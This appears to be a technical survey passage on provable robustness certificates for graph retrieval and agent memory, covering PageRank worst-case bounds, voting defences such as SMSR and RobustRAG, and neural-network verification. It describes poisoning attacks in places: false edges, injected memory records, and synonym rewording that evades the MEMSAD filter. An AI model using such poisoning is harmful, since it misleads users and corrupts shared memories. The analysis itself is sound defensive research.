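Bojchevski and Günnemann derive the hardness of the problem with a global budget from the Link Building problem, in which someone picks k new links to a page to raise its PageRank as much as possible. Olsen had shown that Link Building is W[1]-hard. Researchers therefore expect the exponent of the graph size in the running time to grow with the budget. With a million fragile edges and a budget of six, there are about 10³³ combinations. Under standard assumptions, the proof also rules out a general method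 that gets as close to the optimum as desired in a reasonable time.

They therefore relax the limits on the attacker slightly, which makes the problem linear. Their linear program tracks how much traffic each fragile edge carries when it is open and how much it sends back when it is closed. Within a node, all edges carry equal shares, so the program can count the changed edges by dividing their traffic by that share. Shares differ between nodes, so an exact count across nodes requires quadratic constraints, which make the problem hard again.

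The relaxation weights each changed edge at node i by the traffic at i divided by the most traffic that i could receive under the local budgets, instead of counting it as 1. Policy iteration finds this maximum with the reward set to 1 at i and 0 elsewhere. The weight is never above 1, so every real attack within the budget stays within it under the relaxation, and a positive worst-case lead still proves that the ranking is stable.

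However, an edge change can use much less than 1 unit of the total budget. If each altered node receives half its maximum traffic, a total budget of six allows twelve edge changes. The method may then find an attack that exceeds the real budget, so a failure to certify the order does not by itself prove that an allowed attack can change it. An auditor can apply the suggested edge changes to the graph and see whether the order changes. Loose local budgets raise the maximum traffic, so each edge change uses very little of the total budget.

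*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) extended existing certificates for edge counts to budgets with user-specified weights for insertions and deletions. An operator who makes reviewed edges in a memory hard to delete could give deletions a higher weight than insertions.

### What the 2019 experiments found

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested their certificates on two networks of scientific papers, Cora-ML (2,995 papers in seven classes) and Citeseer (3,312 papers in six classes). They set c to 0.85 and used local budgets that grew with the number of edges at each node. The classifier was more robust than label propagation, which spreads known labels through the graph and ignores the papers' text.

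Lowering the damping factor c significantly increased the share of certified nodes and reduced classification accuracy by at most 0.5%. The accuracy loss may not stay this small in multi-step retrieval, which depends on the longer paths that a lower c suppresses. Classifiers can find useful evidence in a short walk because a paper's neighbours often belong to its own class.

The certified share was higher against deletions alone, and it fell as the local budgets grew. In tests with deletions only, adding a global budget raised the share further. The researchers ran those tests on 150 randomly chosen nodes because a global budget requires separate linear programs for each node. With local budgets alone, one run for each ordered pair of classes covers every node.

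With 10,000 fragile edges, policy iteration needed only a few rounds and took a few seconds on a machine with 20 processor cores. On random graphs with more than 10,000 nodes, computing the certificate also took seconds.

The researchers also trained the classifier to keep its worst-case margins large. This raised the share of certified nodes by around 13% at the attack strength used in training. It did not reduce accuracy on Citeseer, where the F1 score rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the training method. HippoRAG 2's walk has no trained weights that an operator could adjust in this way.

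### What newer certificates add

Work since 2025 has mostly extended exact verification to other graph neural networks, in which each layer combines a node's values with those of its neighbours. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) covers networks that take the sum, maximum or mean of the neighbours' values. The paper's tool, GNNev, handles added and deleted edges under both local and global budgets. For three-layer networks that take sums, with up to two edges deleted, GNNev settled every case within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on Citeseer.

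The computation time grows quickly with the number of fragile edges, so in the tests of additions the researchers treated only a sample of the absent edges as fragile. An exact result then does not cover the absent edges outside the sample. That is acceptable for comparing networks, but it would be a serious gap in a certificate for a memory where an attacker can connect any two nodes.

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) replaces the general-purpose solver with a search. Its program, RobLight, starts with every fragile edge undecided. It runs a quick test that tries to find an attack among the graphs still possible or prove that none exists. If the test does neither, RobLight picks an undecided edge and repeats the test with that edge present and with it absent. RobLight supports undirected edges, and Liu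 and colleagues report that it is faster than GNNev. However, it does not produce a proof that another program can check.

These tools could help with rankings because the equation for x has the form of a graph neural network in which each layer adds a node's reward to c times the average value of its neighbours. Stopping after L layers changes the lead by at most cᴸ⁺¹. If a verifier proves that the L-layer network has a lead greater than cᴸ⁺¹, then the full walk also keeps the order, even with undirected edges and a global budget.

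The number of layers that can be verified limits this method. Lu and colleagues say verification is restricted to very small networks, and give three layers as an example. At c = 0.5, three layers leave an error of up to 0.0625, which is small enough to certify a few clear leads. Certifying a lead of 0.001 would take nine layers. At c = 0.85, the error after three layers is 0.52, which is too large for the method to be useful.

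*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) addresses a different threat, changes to the features (numbers) attached to nodes and edges. It reports that allowing changes to edge features as well as node features made little difference to robustness, but we cannot infer from this what inserting an edge would do.

Fei and colleagues prove a guarantee by changing the ranking. Under their "own-records rule", an edge counts towards a selection only if it touches a record of the writer who added it. A writer can then change another writer's selection only through its own records, in proportion to the score of those records. This needs no search for the worst edges, but it requires reliable information about who wrote each record and edge, and it ignores any edge a writer adds between two records that belong to others.

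### Searching for attacks is cheaper but proves less

Some methods estimate which edges matter without checking every combination of edges. *AURORA* (Kang, Xia and colleagues, 2018) computes how fast a measure of the PageRank scores changes as each edge's weight changes. It then repeatedly removes the most influential edge and recomputes. The time per selected edge grows linearly with the size of the graph.

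Their method is guaranteed to choose edges with at least 63% of the greatest possible combined influence. This does not limit how far the scores can move, because influence here is a sum of rates of change, and removing a whole edge is not a small change. Fei and colleagues similarly use the clean graph to predict which selections a writer can flip.

Such predictions are a good way to look for failures before computing a certificate. If the threat model allows removing the suggested edges and doing so reverses a lead, no sound method can certify that lead. If the order stays the same, changing a different set of edges may still reverse it.

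### The cost for 794 passages

A memory with 794 passages has 794 × 793 = 629,642 ordered pairs. Running all of them would take about 15 days on one machine, assuming roughly two seconds per run based on the 2019 timings. The resulting values of x can be reused for every question. For five seeds, checking a pair takes five multiplications and a sum.

Certifying the top five for a single question involves only 5 × 789 = 3,945 pairs, or about two hours at the same speed. An operator could compute pairs when a question first needs them and save the results. But the saved results apply only to the graph they came from, so a memory that accepts new text every day would soon need new ones.

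A faster test settles most pairs without a separate run for each. For each passage, one run finds its highest possible score and another its lowest, as in the problem that Csáji and colleagues solved. If the lowest score of passage i is above the highest score of passage j, then j can never overtake i. Finding these scores takes 1,588 runs, or 53 minutes, and only the undecided pairs need runs of their own. The test never wrongly certifies a pair, but it can leave a safe pair undecided, because the attacker might need one graph to lower i and a different one to raise j.

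The 11,656 MuSiQue passages form about 136 million ordered pairs, so the full calculation would take more than eight years at two seconds per pair. The faster test would take 13 hours, and probably longer in practice, because the MuSiQue graph has about 1.4 million edges.

One run can serve all questions only if they share a graph. *GAAMA* selects up to 40 seeds, collects the edges within two steps of them and runs PageRank on that part of the graph, so each question needs its own certificate. An added edge can also change which nodes the system collects, so the certificate has to cover that step too.

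### Edge weights and a cap on diverted traffic

The 2019 certificate treats edges as present or absent, but weights are easy to add. Csáji and colleagues point out that their result allows several parallel edges between two nodes, which covers whole-number and fractional weights. In step 3, the result for an edge of weight w is w times as large. An attacker who can add only a limited total weight at a node does best by putting it all on the neighbour with the highest x. If each edge also has its own limit, the attacker does best by filling the neighbours in descending order of x.

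The worst case is especially simple when an attacker can divert only a capped share of traffic. Fercoq and colleagues study the same rule for a webmaster who must keep most of a page's original links. In a crawl of 1,500 pages around one researcher's website, they let each page on the site redirect up to 20% of its traffic. The best strategy sent as much as possible to a lecture page and raised the site's total score by 22.6%.

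They also prove that, when rewards depend only on the page visited, every page the webmaster controls should link to the page with the highest x if allowed. When an attacker tries to lift rival j above item i at c = 0.5, the page with the highest x is always j. If the attacker can divert a share τ at every node, the worst attack sends all of it directly to j. The walker then follows genuine edges with probability c(1 − τ), restarts with probability 1 − c, and jumps to j with probability cτ.

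This is personalized PageRank with a lower damping factor and one extra place to restart. Write π′(v) for the score vector with damping c(1 − τ) and the query's restart vector, and π′(j) for the vector with the same damping and restarts only at j. The attacked scores are

π̃ = ((1 − c)π′(v) + cτπ′(j)) / (1 − c + cτ)

The worst graph can be found without policy iteration. It depends on the rival but not on the protected item, so 794 PageRank calculations, plus one for each question, cover every pair.

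If the attacker can divert 20% of the traffic at every node in the four-node graph, and C is the rival, the formula gives A a score of 0.178 and C a score of 0.122. A stays ahead of C, even though the bound on total movement, 0.4, is far larger than A's lead in the clean graph. B rises from 0.092 to 0.108, but C overtakes it, so B's lead over C is not certified.

The formula also shows that the attacker can always raise the rival's score to at least cτ, where τ is the share cap. If five passages without restart floors are to stay ahead of the rival, all six need scores of at least cτ, but their scores can total no more than c. The top five therefore cannot be certified unless τ is below 1/6, or about 17%. The exact calculation allows a higher cap than the bound on total movement, which required one below 5%, but the shared memory's cap of 20% is still too high.

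### Undirected edges, new nodes and changed seeds

Csáji and colleagues note that the undirected problem is easy without restarts, because a node's score is then its share of all edge ends. With restarts, that formula no longer holds, so the certificate treats each undirected edge as two independent one-way edges. Under a share cap, this can loosen the bound much more than it did in the table for the four-node graph.

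Node C, for example, has a single edge of weight 1. A 20% cap at C limits the attacker's edges there to a weight of 0.25. A real S–C edge could then divert only 6% of the traffic at S, but the formula allows 20%. We can partly close this gap by limiting each one-way edge between existing nodes to the lower of the limits at its two ends. Each node still chooses separately, so policy iteration still works. New nodes undo part of the gain because the relaxation lets a new node forward everything it receives to C.

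If the walk never restarts at new nodes and the certificate doesn't rank them, they all have the same options and no reward, so one spare node whose outgoing edges the attacker fully controls can represent any number of them. Under a pure share cap at c = 0.5, even the spare node is unnecessary, because sending walkers to the rival through a new node only gives them an extra chance to restart on the way.

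If the attacker can also change the restart vector, the worst change moves restart probability from the seed with the lowest x to the node with the highest. In the 20% example, A stays ahead of C even if the attacker also moves 8% of the restart probability from S to C.

| Feature of a real memory | What the certificate assumes | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected edges | Each direction changes independently | Yes |
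| A global budget | No global budget, or the linear program's reduced prices | Yes |
| Variable weights | Any weight up to the enforced limit | Yes |
| New nodes | One spare node under the attacker's control | Yes, if the walk never restarts at new nodes |
| Changed seeds | The worst shift of restart probability within a limit | Yes |
| Too many possible edges | Only a sample or the most influential ones are fragile | No |
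| A different subgraph for each question | The clean subgraph stays the same | No |

Certifying a selection of k items requires many pairwise results. Combining them gives an exact answer when the whole set must stay the same, but can be inconclusive about whether one item stays in the top k. The item is certainly safe if fewer than k others can overtake it. If k or more can, it may still be safe, because each may need a different graph to overtake it and the attacker may be unable to lift them all at once.

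The same method works for ranking groups. If a memory system ranks conversation sessions by summing the scores of their parts, the reward is +1 at every part of the rival session and −1 at every part of the protected one. The number of runs depends on the number of sessions, which is usually much smaller than the number of parts.

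## Guarantees from random deletion and voting

The certificates described so far apply to an existing ranking. Another approach replaces the retriever with a vote. The system ranks items on many copies of the graph or memory, each with parts randomly deleted, and puts the items with the most votes into the prompt. An attacker's edge is missing from most copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. The guarantee covers the voting retriever, which may choose different passages from the original even without an attack.

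### Randomized smoothing

The best-known version comes from image classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and classify each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. If that label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has at most p_B, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result, where

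R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is a Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64.

The probabilities must be estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level. Suppose the classifier gives all of 10,000 noisy copies the same label. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on p_A is still only 0.9993, which limits R to 3.2σ. The confidence level applies to each certificate separately. If an operator certifies 1,000 queries at 95% confidence, then on average up to 50 of the estimates used for those certificates may be too high.

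### Deleting edges at random

Euclidean distance is of little use for edges, which are either present or absent. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, therefore flip edges at random. Each existing edge disappears with probability p₋, and each absent edge appears with probability p₊. The two probabilities have to differ because real graphs contain few of their possible edges. Setting both to 0.01 would add about 79,000 edges to their version of Cora-ML, or 28 per node, when the average node has 6. In the MuSiQue graph, it would add about 47 million edges to the existing 1.4 million.

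The certificate calculates the lowest vote share that any classifier with the same share on the clean graph could have after a given number of edge additions and deletions. The calculation takes no longer for a large graph than for a small one.

The case p₊ = 0, where the noise only deletes edges, is easy to work out by hand. Let p be the share of reduced copies in which a passage reaches the top five, and suppose an attacker adds r edges. A copy loses all r of them with probability p₋ʳ, and is then a reduced copy of the clean graph. The passage's share after the attack is therefore at least p · p₋ʳ, and it keeps its majority if this is above 0.5. The table gives the clean share p required for this.

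| Edges deleted from each copy | 1 false edge | 3 false edges | 6 false edges | 12 false edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.98 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.94 | Impossible |
| 97% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

A guarantee against six false edges requires randomly deleting at least 89% of the edges in each copy, however strong the vote is. Deletions by an attacker are easier to withstand. When each copy loses 90% of its edges, a passage needs a clean share of 0.73 to survive the attacker's deletion of any six edges, compared with 0.94 for six additions.

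A majority rule doesn't return a fixed number of passages, since up to nine can each reach the top five in more than half of the copies. To return exactly five, the system can rank passages by the share of copies in which they reach the top five. The certificate must then show that every selected passage's lowest possible share is above every other passage's highest possible share. This requires several estimates to hold at once, so each needs a higher confidence level. Jia, Cao and colleagues extended smoothing to top-k outputs in a 2020 paper on image classifiers.

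Recommender systems have a similar certificate. *PORE*, a 2023 paper by Jia, Liu and colleagues, builds recommenders from random subsets of users and combines their lists by voting, which limits the damage that fake users can do. A fake user resembles a malicious writer in a shared memory, because leaving that user out of a sample removes all of their ratings at once.

The main practical obstacle is the number of runs. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) certifies classifiers at 95% confidence using 10,000 random samples. With that many samples, a retriever that took a tenth of a second per walk would need nearly 17 minutes for one question.

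### Splitting the edges into 31 groups

Dividing the edges into fixed groups takes far fewer model runs than random deletion, and the guarantee is deterministic, so it has no confidence level. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) hashes each edge's two endpoints to a number, which assigns the edge to exactly one group. It then runs a graph neural network on each group's graph separately and returns the label with the most votes.

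To apply this to retrieval, suppose the system splits a memory's edges into 31 groups, and each group's graph votes for its highest-ranked passage. Passage A gets 24 votes and passage B gets 7. Each edge that an attacker adds or deletes changes only one group's graph, and therefore at most one vote. After eight such changes, A still wins by at least 16 votes to 15. A ninth could give B the win. In general, A is guaranteed to win if the number of changed edges is at most half its lead in votes, or less than half if B would win a tie.

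Eight edges is more than the six that Fei and colleagues used to change many of HippoRAG 2's selections. The guarantee also holds for edges of any weight, anywhere in the graph, so a global budget causes no difficulty. It covers systems that rescale their scores or choose a different subgraph for each question, as long as each group's ranking depends only on that group's edges. These features complicated the exact worst-case calculation, but a guarantee based on counting votes doesn't depend on how the retriever turns a graph into a ranking.

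Random deletion could give an even stronger guarantee with the same vote share. If each copy lost 30/31 of its edges at random and A won in 24/31 of the copies, the earlier formula would certify A against 13 added edges instead of 8. This is because an attacker who knows a fixed hash can aim every false edge at a group that votes for A, but can't choose which copies keep the false edges when the deletions are random.

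If each group votes for five passages instead of one, there are 155 votes, and a change to one group can replace all five of its votes. The top-five set then stays the same after m edge changes if the passage in fifth place leads the one in sixth by more than 2m votes.

### What a thirty-first of the edges can still find

For classifiers, partitioning works well even with very small groups. Li and Wang report that about 70% of test nodes keep a provably correct label when an attacker changes 200 edges. Tolerating 200 changes requires at least 400 groups, so an average group has at most 0.25% of the edges. A classifier can work with so few edges because a node's own features, such as the words of a paper, already suggest its label. In ranking, however, a passage with no restart floor gets a score only if the walker can reach it along the edges.

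A route of two edges survives only if both edges fall into the same group, which happens with probability 1/31. For three edges, the probability is 1/961. Since each edge belongs to one group, no route can survive in more than one. To receive score in 24 groups, a passage therefore needs at least 24 routes from the seeds, no two of which share an edge, so it must have at least 24 edges itself. In the four-node graph, A has a single edge and could receive at most one vote.

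Nodes in the MuSiQue graph have about 29 edges on average, which leaves 0.93 per node in each group. Without the synonym edges, the averages are 5.8 and 0.19. Many groups would contain no route to the passage needed to answer a question, and those groups should abstain. If 9 groups voted for A, 2 voted for B and 20 abstained, the result would survive only three false edges.

Restarting the walk at passages, as in HippoRAG 2's published design, would give every group something to rank. But where few routes remain, the ranking would mostly follow the restart weights, so the vote would become more like plain embedding search. Using five groups instead of 31 would give each group a fifth of the edges, but even a unanimous vote would then withstand only two false edges.

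Nobody seems to have measured this loss on a real memory. As of December 2026, no published method appears to apply smoothing or partition voting directly to graph retrieval, though relevant work may be easy to miss in such a new area. The closest work is *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025), where subgraphs vote on the k edges that best explain a classifier's prediction. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses the same kind of edge hash, but trains a separate classifier on each group to protect against poisoned training graphs.

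### When one change affects many votes

The limit of one changed vote per edge depends on how the system assigns edges to groups. Both directions of an undirected edge must go into the same group, which Li and Wang ensure by always putting the endpoint with the smaller index first. If a system hashed S→C and C→S separately, one undirected edge could change two votes, and the result of 24 to 7 would be guaranteed against only four false edges. Node identifiers must also stay the same when the memory grows, because renumbering existing nodes would move many genuine edges to different groups.

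The groups have separate edges but share all the nodes. An extra node is harmless in any group where it has no edges, provided the walk never restarts at it. However, a planted seed takes restart probability from the genuine seeds in all 31 graphs. The restart vector must therefore come from trusted data, or each group must compute its own from the triples assigned to it.

Added text is a greater problem because, at the MuSiQue graph's density, one new passage would add edges to about 30 of the 31 groups, and the result can withstand the loss of only eight votes.

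Li and Wang's variant for attackers who add nodes puts all the edges leaving a node into one group, so a new node changes at most one vote however many edges it has. Their proof relies on how graph neural networks pass information between nodes, and it doesn't carry over to a random walk. Connecting a new node to an existing one also diverts walkers from the existing node's other edges, which affects the existing node's group. A new node with ten neighbours could therefore change up to eleven votes.

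Assigning edges by document would limit a planted document to one group. But a passage's links to its own phrases would also be in only one group, so the passage could gain at most one vote through the graph. Li and Wang reject a similar split of the nodes because each node would receive a single vote, which makes the guarantee empty.

### Voting over stored records

Existing certificates for agent memory are based on deleting and voting on records instead of edges. *SMSR* (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval; Sharma, 2026) protects a store that many users write to and that an agent searches by embedding similarity.

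A trusted server signs every record with a secret key, and the retriever ignores records without a valid signature. The signature covers the record's text, session and time. Sharma tested this on 15 invented questions about company policy. When an attacker wrote false records directly into the database, signatures cut the attack success rate from 93–100% to zero. Signatures cannot stop a legitimate user from adding a false record through the normal channel, because the server signs that record too.

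For this case, SMSR retrieves the 20 most similar signed records and takes five random samples of five records each. A language model answers the question from each sample, and a judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The most common label decides which answer the user gets.

Suppose t of the m retrieved records are false. A draw of k records avoids all the false ones with probability

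q = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from m. With one false record among 20, q is 0.75, so each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is 10.4%. This is Sharma's certified limit, and it allows for the worst case in which every draw with a false record produces a malicious answer.

| False records | Limit with 20 retrieved records | Measured success | Limit with 10 genuine records plus the false ones | Measured success |
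|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | Not tested | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | Not tested | 94.5% | 92.7% |

In the main result, attacks using one signed false record succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 10.9%). The rate was the same with a second language model. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which then wrote the false record itself. SMSR cut the success rate in this test from 65.3% to 5.3% over 150 trials.

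SMSR takes ten model calls per question instead of one, and its accuracy on clean questions falls from 90% to 85%. A-MemGuard, which compares answers given with and without the memory, allowed only 3.8% of attacks on the same 20-record store. Because A-MemGuard has no certificate, SMSR's advantage over it is the guarantee rather than the measured attack success rate.

Attacks succeed much less often when votes are counted by verdict instead of exact wording. False answers tend to repeat the same claim, while clean answers vary in phrasing and split their votes if wording is counted. In one run of 15 questions, 93.3% of attacks succeeded with voting by exact wording and 13.3% with voting by verdict on the same draws.

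However, the proof wrongly assumes that a malicious answer wins only if more than half of the verdicts are malicious. The procedure chooses the most common of three possible verdicts, so two malicious verdicts out of five can tie for first place (2–2–1), and three out of seven can win outright (3–2–2). If ties went to the attacker, the limit for one false record among 20 would be 36.7% with five draws and 24.4% with seven, not the 7.1% that Sharma gives for seven. In the smaller store, attacks with reworded false records succeeded slightly more often than the stated limit in all three cases, for example 43.1% against a limit of 41.5%. Sampling error could explain this, but ties could also contribute. Refusing to answer without a strict majority would fix the problem in the proof.

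The judge is another weak point. Each test question came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one, which a deployed judge would not have.

SMSR's proof doesn't cover a false edge that never enters the prompt. If such an edge changes which genuine records reach the pool, the number of false records and the certified limit both remain zero. Signing edges as well as records would block edges from outsiders, but not from an authorised writer. Limiting that writer's influence by voting would require deleting edges before each walk, which would lose routes as described above.

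### Voting over retrieved passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence applied after retrieval. The language model answers from each retrieved passage separately, and RobustRAG combines the answers. An attacker who inserts k′ passages into a list of k pushes out only the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the other k − k′ give the same answers as before. In a multiple-choice question, the winning answer is safe if it leads by more than k′ votes among those k − k′ passages. With ten passages, one of them false, RobustRAG provably answered 69–71% of multiple-choice questions correctly.

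Votes are harder to count when answers are free text, so one version of RobustRAG votes on keywords. If a keyword must appear in two answers to be kept, and one passage is false, the attacker controls only the words that appear in exactly one genuine answer, since words in two or more are always kept and words in none never are. To compute the certificate, RobustRAG generates a final answer for every combination of the words the attacker controls and uses the worst one. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate passages give to each possible next word. Across both versions, 26–38% of short-answer questions had a provably correct answer.

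Here the attacker changes the retrieved text. The proof for inserted passages doesn't cover false edges, because a false edge can push out the top passage instead of the last one and may replace several at once. But Xiang and colleagues also consider attackers who can replace any k′ passages, which suggests a way to combine the two kinds of guarantee. If a graph certificate proved that an attacker can change at most k′ of the retrieved passages, RobustRAG could limit the effect on the answer, even if the replacements were genuine. However, RobustRAG reads passages separately, so it fails on questions that require combining several passages. Xiang and colleagues tested only single-step questions and suggest breaking harder ones into parts.

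*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets an answer from each document separately, then uses another model to test every pair of answers for contradiction. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents.

With perfect contradiction detection, this keeps exactly the genuine documents whenever they are the majority. Under the theorem for imperfect detection, if at most a fifth of the documents are false, the risk of keeping one falls exponentially as the list grows. However, the rate of false alarms between genuine documents must also fall, to below 6.3% for eight genuine documents and below 1.3% for 40. Shen and colleagues' contradiction model is about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures don't measure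 false alarms directly, but they suggest the condition is hard to meet.

In tests, the method worked well without meeting such strict conditions. When the last of ten documents carried malicious instructions, the accuracy of ordinary retrieval with the Mistral-7B model fell from 64% to 12% on questions about recent news, while accuracy with ReliabilityRAG fell from 70% to 60%.

For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples that favour highly ranked documents and compares the resulting answers. With 50 documents and the weights used in the tests, a sample of two includes the top document 19% of the time and the last one about 0.1% of the time. Favouring high ranks is sensible for web search, where reaching the top is difficult, and Shen and colleagues mention PageRank as a possible source of the weights. In a graph memory, though, a false edge can raise a misleading passage to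 the top, and the sampling would then favour it. The method's graph of contradictions is separate from the memory's graph, and the proof covers only false documents. Genuine passages retrieved through a false edge may not contradict one another.

More recent certificates also focus on text. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes documents whose internal representations in a separate model are outliers, and its guarantee assumes that most documents are not poisoned. *PRA-RAG* (2026) limits how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined evidence. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) moves the defence to the retrieval stage but still targets poisoned documents.

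### Rejecting suspicious records before storage

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) instead guarantees that a filter will detect certain false records before the agent stores them. A false record must resemble a question for the agent to retrieve it, so the filter compares each new record's embedding with those of recent questions. It rejects the record if the similarity is unusually high for genuine text.

Let Δ be the amount by which a false record's similarity to the target question exceeds that of the closest genuine record in a reference set. The filter is certain to detect the false record if

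Δ > κσ̂ + η

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the genuine records' scores, κ sets how strict the filter is, and η allows for calibration error. Gowda calls this a certified detection radius. In one attack, Δ was 0.13 and the threshold was 0.08, so the condition held. The proof also assumes that the target question is among the recent ones and is typical of them.

The radius doesn't limit what an attacker can do, because the guarantee doesn't cover false records with a smaller Δ. Replacing about four or five words per record with synonyms let 80–100% of the false records past the filter, and the agent retrieved them no less often. Even without these replacements, the filter caught only 40% of the false records in one attack and 20% in another. In a third attack, it caught none until Gowda calibrated it on questions containing the attacker's trigger phrase, after which it caught all of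 them.

Sharma argues that no filter based on content alone can give a worst-case guarantee, because false text can be as fluent and relevant as genuine text. The proof assumes that a filter accepts relevant text, whereas MEMSAD can reject text for being too relevant, so the two results are compatible. However, the success of synonyms supports Sharma's case for recording who wrote each entry.

MEMSAD's proof is about the embeddings of records, so it doesn't cover a false edge between two existing nodes. The edge may have no text to embed. Even if the system stores a sentence with it, that sentence doesn't have to resemble any question, because the agent never has to retrieve it.

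## How certificates for neural classifiers compare

Most research on certified robustness concerns neural networks that classify images. That field has shared benchmarks, networks trained to be certifiable, and an annual competition between verification programs. Graph retrieval seems to have none of these yet, so the results for classifiers are the best available guide to what mature certificates can achieve.

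An image classifier scores each label and returns the one with the highest score. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The usual threat model is a norm ball, the set of all images within a distance ε of the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can change every colour value by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others. A certificate proves that the margin stays positive everywhere in the ball.

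*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Many verifiers therefore compute only a lower bound on the margin, which makes them sound but incomplete.

### Four bounds for one small network

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU units:

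h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The correct label always scores 2.5, and the only other label scores h₁ + h₂. The clean input is (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5. The attacker can move each coordinate anywhere between −1 and 1.

Interval bound propagation passes the range of each value through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit lies between 0 and 2. This gives a lower bound on the margin of 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which is negative, so the method cannot certify the prediction. The bound is too low because it allows both units to equal 2 at once, but h₁ equals 2 only at (1, 1), where h₂ is 0.

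A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If the value z entering a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which here is (z + 2)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel because the lines still depend on the inputs, a dependence that intervals discard. The margin is now at least −0.5, which doesn't settle the present case. If the correct label scored 3.5, the lines would be enough to certify it, but intervals would still fail.

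Branch and bound splits the problem wherever a bound is too loose:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive and x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 2, so the margin is again at least 0.5.
- If both are positive, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5.

These cases cover every allowed input, so the label is safe, and 0.5 is the exact worst case. However, each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so thirty of them could produce more than a billion.

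If a classifier's margin has a Lipschitz bound L, moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Ld, so the label is safe within a radius equal to the clean margin divided by L. In the example, each of the two layers of weights can stretch ℓ2 distances by at most √2, and the ReLUs don't stretch them. L is therefore at most 2, which gives a radius of 1.25. This radius is exact for ℓ2 changes, since the margin falls to zero at (1.25, 0). But it doesn't certify the whole square of allowed inputs, because the corners are 1.41 from the centre.

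Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives a bound L far above the network's true constant. Ten layers that can each double a distance give L = 1,024, even if no input is stretched that much by every layer. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. With several labels, the certified ℓ2 radius of such a network is its margin divided by √2, which can be computed by running the network once.

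A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the classifier's Lipschitz constant is known. In a plot by Brau and colleagues, the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 classifier falls from 10.2 at one image to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably labels correctly under every change to the image within a given radius. The table gives recent results for CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so 2/255 is two of the usual 255 brightness steps.

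| Dataset | Norm and radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% |

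The ℓ2 results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled Lipschitz-bounded networks to two billion parameters. The ℓ∞ results come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) for CIFAR-10 and from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) for reduced ImageNet. De Palma notes that Lipschitz-based networks do better than ReLU networks at the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so 35.5% is not the best possible result at that radius.

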